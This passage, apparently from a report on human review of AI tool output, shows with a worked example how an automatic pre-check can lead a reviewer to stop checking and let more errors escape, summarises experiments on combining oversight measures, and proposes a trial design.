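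Measures can also undermine each other. Suppose a reviewer checks the tool's output only when its error rate is above 5%. The tool is wrong in 6% of cases, so she checks it, and errors escape in 1.2% of cases. The organisation then adds an automatic pre-check that removes half of the errors before she sees them. The error rate she sees falls to 3%, so she stops checking and all the remaining errors escape. The pre-check works as intended, but the rate of escaped errors rises from 1.2% to 3%.

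Few experiments have tested measures in combination. MASAI, the largest field example, tested only the full package of measures. Ghosh and colleagues found that asking people two kinds of question about an agent's plan worked no better than asking only about its assumptions. Jain and colleagues combined a bonus with a display of evidence and found no clear gain over the display alone. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus both to people who had to correct errors and to people who only had to flag them, and the bonus made no meaningful difference.

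The two bonus experiments don't test the arithmetic above, because their tools were wrong so often that checking was already worthwhile. A proper test would use a tool that is wrong about 2% of the time and assign reviewers to easier checks, a higher stake, both or neither. If checking is all-or-nothing, the catch rate should rise sharply only in the group with both. Each reviewer would meet only about ten errors in 500 cases, so the trial would need many reviewers or several weeks of work, which may be why such trials are rare.
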